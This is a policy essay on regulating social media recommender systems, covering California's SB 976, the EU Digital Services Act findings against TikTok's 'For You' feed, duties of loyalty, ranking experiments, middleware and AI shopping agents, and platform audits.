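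California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before platforms show children "addictive feeds", and by default limits children to an hour a day. Companies are challenging the law, and in August a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend it in the meantime. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, criticises that decision. He complains that the law's definition of such feeds covers practically any personalised recommendations, and he finds it incoherent for the First Amendment to protect a company's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one.

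The charge of incoherence can be answered, because a company removes a slur for its content, whereas a feed ranked by minutes watched may promote a video without anyone, or anything, considering what it contains. The Moody majority left that distinction open. Masnick's complaint about breadth is harder to answer, because a definition that includes nearly every personalised feed would also catch one that ranks by a child's stated interests. The Supreme Court may soon consider the same arguments. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that in August Meta asked the justices to review a Nevada decision that lets the state pursue claims of addictive design. Meta argues that the First Amendment and Section 230 both bar such claims.

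### Europe's duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes duties on platforms before anyone has proved an injury. Under Article 34, any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, every year and before major changes, the systemic risks that arise from its design and algorithms. These include risks to children, public health and users' mental well-being, and the company must consider how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires the company to reduce these risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender system.

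These duties apply directly to the version of the fictional summer in which nobody checked. In an American negligence case, the managers' failure to check would matter only after somebody had been harmed and had traced the harm to them. Under the Digital Services Act, a large enough company breaks the law by failing to check, even if no café loses a customer. Regulators don't have to prove the managers' intent, and they can act on a small increase in risk across a whole population, which individual plaintiffs can rarely prove.

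The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has invoked these duties several times in 2026. In February it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the Commission said then that TikTok "seems to fail" to take effective measures against the risks. In July it issued preliminary findings about the protection of minors on TikTok, and others against Meta.

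In November the European Commission turned to TikTok's ranking of videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect": the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the Commission considers TikTok in breach of both its duty to assess this risk adequately and its duty to do enough to reduce it. She expects the findings to matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

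TikTok does have safeguards, including a "not interested" button. But in the Commission's preliminary view, which Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* summarises, the software gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. A simple formula shows how that could happen. Suppose a feed gives each video one point per predicted second of viewing, and takes off 10 points if the user has pressed "not interested" on a similar one. (TikTok's real formula is surely more complicated.)

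| | Diet video | Dance video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted seconds watched | 45 | 25 |
| Penalty after "not interested" | −10 | 0 |
| Score with viewing time | 35 | 25 |
| Score without viewing time | −10 | 0 |

A girl who presses a button to reject one diet video will still get another next, because she tends to watch them. If the company stops using watch time to rank videos, her request decides the order.

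The Commission has asked TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on what users say they want, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. None of the American verdicts or settlements in the table intervenes so directly in how a platform ranks content. The Los Angeles jury could award money for the effects of Meta's design, but it couldn't tell the company what to optimise.

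TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that its users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The disagreement is partly about facts that TikTok's records could settle, such as how many diet videos appear in the hour after someone presses the button.

These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can now respond to them. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. A fine of that size could exceed what the company earns from the extra viewing, but it would not compensate anyone the videos had harmed.

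## Changing what platforms pursue: duties of loyalty, new ranking goals and user control

A court can make a company pay for pursuing viewing time, but someone still has to decide what the company should pursue instead. Legislators could require the company to be loyal to its users. Engineers could rank posts by something other than engagement. Users could take over part of the ranking, perhaps with AI software that works for them.

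### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers learn things about their patients and clients that they could use against them, and the people they advise usually can't judge the advice. The law therefore treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, who must put those people's interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them, and they encourage users to trust them. He proposed that the law treat these companies as "information fiduciaries".

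Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A doctor who notices a suspicious mole should mention it, whereas a video service wouldn't have to look after its viewers' health. But it couldn't use what it knows about viewers to manipulate them. In the case of the student who had promised himself he would stay off a social app until his exam, a loyal company could still send notifications, but it couldn't single out people who were trying to stay away and send them the messages most likely to bring them back.

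This remedy limits the goals managers may pursue but lets them choose the formula. A court or regulator would check compliance, usually after a complaint, by examining how the company had used what it knew about its users.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company with a duty of loyalty to its users would have to serve both them and its shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a feature raises profits by keeping people scrolling when they would rather stop, the directors would have to fail either the users or the shareholders.

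Khan and Pozen also thought the duty didn't fit the business model. If a doctor charged nothing, lived on payments from firms that advertise to his patients, and earned more the longer they stayed in the clinic, few people would call him loyal just because he kept their records private. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from reducing their power.

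Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must seek profit within the law. Shareholders can't complain that a company refused to dump its waste illegally, and if a statute required loyalty to users, they couldn't complain about that either. He accepted that some ways of making money would have to change, since that is the purpose of the duty. He also saw no reason governments couldn't enforce competition law at the same time.

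His reply resolves the legal conflict, but managers would still have a financial reason to interpret loyalty as loosely as possible. Suppose a disloyal feature earns £40 million a year, and each year a regulator has a one in ten chance of proving the breach and imposing a £200 million fine. The expected fine is £20 million a year, so the feature is still profitable. The regulator would have to double either the fine or its chance of success to cancel the gain.

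Loyalty is also harder to define when a company owes it to many users than when a doctor owes it to one patient. A man who writes insinuations wants an audience, his neighbours want a calmer feed, and the company owes loyalty to all of them. Even a single user may want to keep scrolling at night and regret it the next morning. And the duty protects only users. The mayor's wife, whose café lost its customers, could invoke it only if she had an account, and then only for how the company had treated her as a user.

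### Experiments with other rankings

A company changes its ranking goal by replacing or reweighting the quantities in the score. It can test the change, and outsiders can check some of the effects by collecting the feeds that people see.

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues tested this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. They recruited about 23,000 volunteers on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave a randomly chosen group newest-first feeds for three months. This group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content as the comparison group, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other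 party didn't measurably change.

In a companion study, Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and this didn't reduce polarisation either. Both results apply to a few months around one election, when everyone else's feed stayed the same. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, during the newest-first experiment, Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking to limit misinformation. The comparison group therefore wasn't seeing Facebook's usual feed, which makes it harder to say what effects the usual feed has.

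Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, made a more precise change without needing a platform's permission. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others, and left the feeds of comparison groups alone.

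People who saw less of this material felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. The change is small, though Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation. The experiment also gives better evidence about the cause than switching feeds to newest-first, which changes everything in them at once. But it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether writers would find subtler ways to be hostile if X reordered everyone's feed like this.

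*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a field experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, may explain why switching an algorithm off has often done so little. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from newest-first to the ranked feed used X more and adopted more conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who moved the other way didn't change their views back. Neither group changed party or became measurably more hostile to the other side.

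Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was turned off. A company that adopts a better formula would therefore still be using lists of followed accounts that the old formula partly shaped. To undo that effect, it might also have to ask users which accounts they still want to follow.

### Approval from both sides

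A company could rank by what people say they want, which on Twitter in 2023 differed most from what its algorithm chose when the posts were political. It could also reward posts that people who usually disagree both approve of, an approach known as bridging. X already does this for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. X has published the model, which in simplified form explains each rating of a note as

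rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these from the ratings themselves, without asking anyone about politics. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who keep agreeing with one another. Only approval that shared viewpoints can't explain counts toward a note's quality.

In this invented example, all raters are equally generous, viewpoints are either −1 or +1, and 80 percent of raters are at +1. Note A has a quality of 0.1 and a slant of 0.6, and note B has a quality of 0.3 and no slant. A's slant raises its average rating among the raters at +1 by 0.6 and lowers it among the others by 0.6.

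| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average effect of slant | 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Average rating, above the overall average | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The majority's favourite wins on average ratings, and the less partisan note wins on quality.

Bridging can go wrong when both sides share a mistake or one side rejects a fact. In the fictional network's town, supporters of every party might enjoy the insinuations about the mayor, so a bridging score would keep those posts near the top. An accurate report that embarrasses only one party might get a low score because that party's supporters dislike it. A campaign group could also have its members rate notes as their opponents do for a few months, so that their later approval of the group's own notes looks like support from the other side.

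### Why every new goal is another proxy

Surveys and bridging scores are proxies, just as clicks are, and people who want an audience will work on whatever the platform measures.

Suppose a video maker has ten hours to spend on a video. Each hour of research adds 1 point to how much viewers benefit and 1 point to the rating they give in a survey. Each hour spent on a touching ending adds nothing to the benefit but 2 points to the rating. Ten hours of research would therefore produce 10 points of benefit and 10 rating points, while ten hours on the ending would produce no benefit and 20 rating points. If a platform starts ranking videos by the survey, she has a reason to stop doing research.

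The platform can game the measure too. A company that has promised regulators that its users will be satisfied could send its surveys after funny videos at lunchtime rather than after an hour of scrolling at midnight. It could also ignore the people who don't reply. If it surveys 1,000 people, and 80 of the 100 who reply are satisfied, it can advertise 80 percent satisfaction without knowing whether the other 900 are satisfied.

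Some replacements are still much better than others. A user's favourable answer a week later is harder to fake than a click, and several measures are harder to game than one. A company can keep one measure out of the ranking and use it only as a check. However, managers will choose changes that raise this measure if their bonuses depend on it, making it a target too.

### Feeds that don't use a profile

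The law can also let users turn off personalized ranking. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the European Union to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user. On TikTok, that version of the "For You" feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. A regulator can check compliance fairly easily by giving two test accounts different histories and comparing their feeds with profiling turned off.

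In November 2026, an unnamed European Commission official told Politico that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the unprofiled feed. The Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság repeats the figure in *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). Politico's report includes no data set, so it isn't clear whether the figure counts people who have ever tried the option or people who use it now.

Some users surely like TikTok's ranking, but the 0.2 percent figure doesn't prove that users in general do. The profiled feed is the default, many users may not know there is another, and a list of generally popular videos is a poor substitute for videos about one's own interests. People may choose differently when they are guided through the options, as participants were by the surveys in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where most set limits and kept them. To learn how far the figure reflects what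 users prefer, TikTok could ask a random group of new users to choose between the two feeds, with neither selected in advance, and ask them again a month later.

Finer controls also have problems. TikTok lets users reset their "For You" feed, but Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* notes that the app then starts to count their viewing again. A woman who lingers on diet videos could have a feed full of them again within days. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects of controls that work. A company therefore can't show that a control works by reporting that users like it.

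In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would give adults simpler switches for turning off some platform features and give minors additional protection. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists autoplay, unprompted notifications and streaks among the features that adults could turn off. But a user would have to know that the switches exist, and one who turned autoplay off would still get the company's ranking. The proposal isn't law yet, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses, because the European Parliament and the governments of the member states haven't taken positions.

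### Letting someone else do the ranking

Instead of a plain feed, a user could choose a ranking made by another organisation, such as a newspaper, a church or a small software company. The platform would keep hosting the posts, and the outside service (often called middleware) would sort them. Bluesky lets its users subscribe to feeds that other people have built, such as Paper Skygest.

Elsewhere the idea has mostly stalled. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, explain that conventional ranking needs large records of what people watch and click, which the platforms won't share, citing competition and data protection. Data protection is at least partly a genuine concern, because a service that sorts a user's feed may need to read what the user's friends posted for a limited audience, and those friends haven't agreed to that.

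Middleware leaves the platform in control of the earlier stages. If the platform picks a thousand candidates from billions of posts and hands over only those, the outside service can't recover the rest. The service also has to earn money. A free service funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling, although users could leave it without losing their friends.

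### Software that chooses for the user

Lazar and colleagues propose a recommender that could work even if platforms refuse to share their data. A large language model can compare a post with a description of what the user wants, so it doesn't need data on how millions of other people responded. A woman could write "news about my town, but no gossip about people's private lives", see how the software had interpreted this, and correct it. The software could also combine posts from several sites into one feed. If it still found her friends' posts after she had left a platform, it might weaken the collective traps that keep people there.

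This moves the final choice from the platform's side to the user's. Serious technical problems remain, including paying to run the model, finding suitable posts without a central database, and preventing hidden instructions in posts from taking control of the software. Lazar and colleagues think researchers can solve these problems, but they warn that if only the existing platforms build such software, it will probably reflect those platforms' incentives.

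Two position papers consider AI agents, which can act for people as well as choose for them. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) expects agents to matter most for purchases, where the result is what counts, unlike films, which people have to watch themselves. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), who all work at Spotify, reach a similar conclusion in *Who Are We Recommending To?*. Spotify has an interest in people continuing to see its recommendations themselves, but the paper's reasons are sensible. They think people can safely delegate a decision if they can say in advance what they want, the agent can check that it got what they asked for, and a mistake would do little harm.

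By this standard, an agent can reorder printer paper without asking anyone. Choosing what to watch tonight is a poor task for an agent even though little depends on it, because people often discover what they want by looking at the options, and software can't verify that they enjoyed what they watched. Planning a honeymoon fails all three tests. Agents could still make a shortlist in such cases, so the disagreement with Lazar and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they want software to filter a feed that a person would still read.

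### Whose goals would the agent pursue?

Sun distinguishes three objectives in a purchase. The buyer wants something she may only partly be able to describe, such as a light laptop with a long battery life. Her agent turns this into conditions it can check, such as a weight under 1.2 kilograms and a battery life of at least 16 hours. The shop wants sales and revenue. Even a completely honest agent pursues a proxy for what the buyer wants. If she tells it to "buy a reliable laptop for work", it might pick the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore the weight, which she hadn't thought to mention.

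Sellers can game this proxy as well. Tricks aimed at human shoppers, such as a countdown clock beside the price, work less well on software, so Sun expects some sellers to adjust their product data instead. For example, a seller could list a laptop's battery life as 16 hours even if it lasts that long only with the screen nearly dark. But an agent has one advantage over the buyer, since it can compare offers from many shops in seconds and look for reviews that contradict the listing.

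The company that provides the agent has an objective too. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, point out that AI tools can take the information from a web page without the advertisements. This breaks the usual bargain, in which people look at advertisements in return for free material. Somebody still has to pay for the material and the agent. If the user doesn't, sellers may offer to, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that it will be hard to tell paid influence from signs of quality in data that only software reads.

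In the earlier example of a marketplace with two kettles, one worth 10 to the shopper and the other worth 8, the maker of the second kettle could stop paying the marketplace for promotion and pay the agent's provider a commission instead. The shopper would then be no better off, and she might be worse off because she would have stopped looking at the other kettles herself.

Under Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, users would choose whether an AI agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. But if the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation every time, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The rule would make agents that earn commissions less convenient, since people use agents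 to avoid such questions. It could also fail as cookie notices have, if people learn to press "yes" without reading.

The agent also needs access to the shop. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, cancelled an order Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops for its users. William Fry reports that, on the evidence before the court, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. The ruling helps people who want to send an agent to a site whose owner would rather keep it out, but it doesn't decide what the agent owes them once it is there.

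Balkin's duty of loyalty may suit these agents better than it suits feeds. An agent acts for one person on her instructions, much as a lawyer does, and doesn't have to balance readers' interests against writers'. Khan and Pozen's objection still applies, though, if the agent's provider earns its money from sellers' commissions. A monthly fee from the user would reduce that conflict of interest but exclude people who can't afford it.

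### What an audit would have to see

All these remedies depend on somebody finding out what a platform really pursues, and a company's own report isn't enough. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), the European Commission says that TikTok had identified some of the problems with its feed in its own risk assessments but hadn't properly analysed them. In the earlier case about addictive design, the Commission also drew on TikTok's internal data and documents. *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (IT-Online, 2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

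An auditor would first need the weights, the predictions they multiply and any later adjustments. The auditor should also draw a random sample of recent requests from the company's logs, recalculate the scores and check whether they put the posts in the order users saw. This would reveal whether the company runs the formula it has disclosed, which X's published code does not show.

But the weights show only the current formula. The auditor would also need the results of the tests managers use to choose between versions, including results for changes they rejected. Here are three invented examples.

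| Tested change | Minutes watched | Users who call their time well spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2% | −0.5 points | Launched |
| B | −1% | +2 points | Rejected |
| C | −0.5% | +3 points | Launched |

Let k be the percentage of minutes the company will give up to gain one point of satisfaction. By launching A, the company showed that it values 2 percent of minutes more than half a point of satisfaction, so k is below 4. By rejecting B, it showed that 2k is below 1, so k is below 0.5. By launching C, it showed that 3k is above 0.5, so k is above about 0.17. The company will therefore trade between about 0.17 and 0.5 percent of its minutes for each point. Its rejection of B is inconsistent with any claim by its chief executive that satisfaction always comes first.

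This method applies revealed preferences to the company instead of its users, and it has similar weaknesses. Managers may have rejected B because it cost too much to run or crashed on old phones. An auditor would need to see dozens of decisions, and the memos explaining them, before drawing a conclusion. A company that published only the changes it launched would leave out B, the most informative row in the table.

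Targets are also worth looking for. If a team's bonus depends on how many people still use the app after 90 days, its members will search for features that raise that number, whatever the ranking formula contains. Retention targets also show what the company will count as success next year, which can't be learned from the current weights or last year's tests.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to measure some of this. They define "pull" as the value a platform delivers to a user, divided by the most it could deliver given what it knows about her. "Push" is the same fraction for someone who wants her attention, such as an advertiser. Suppose the marketplace's top position counts fully and the second position counts half. With the better kettle on top, the shopper gets 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. With the promoted kettle on top, she gets 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 13, so pull falls from 1 to about 0.93. If the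 promoted kettle's maker cares only about where its kettle appears, push rises from 0.5 to 1.

Platforms already estimate value in order to rank, so an auditor could calculate both numbers from existing records. But these estimates usually come from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that what people attend to can differ from what is good for them. If a company estimated value by minutes watched, a feed full of strangers' arguments could score a perfect 1 for pull. The auditor would have to collect answers from users independently and compare them with the estimates.

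Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can already require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems, and each platform must pay for an outside audit every year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator would learn more from auditors it chose itself.
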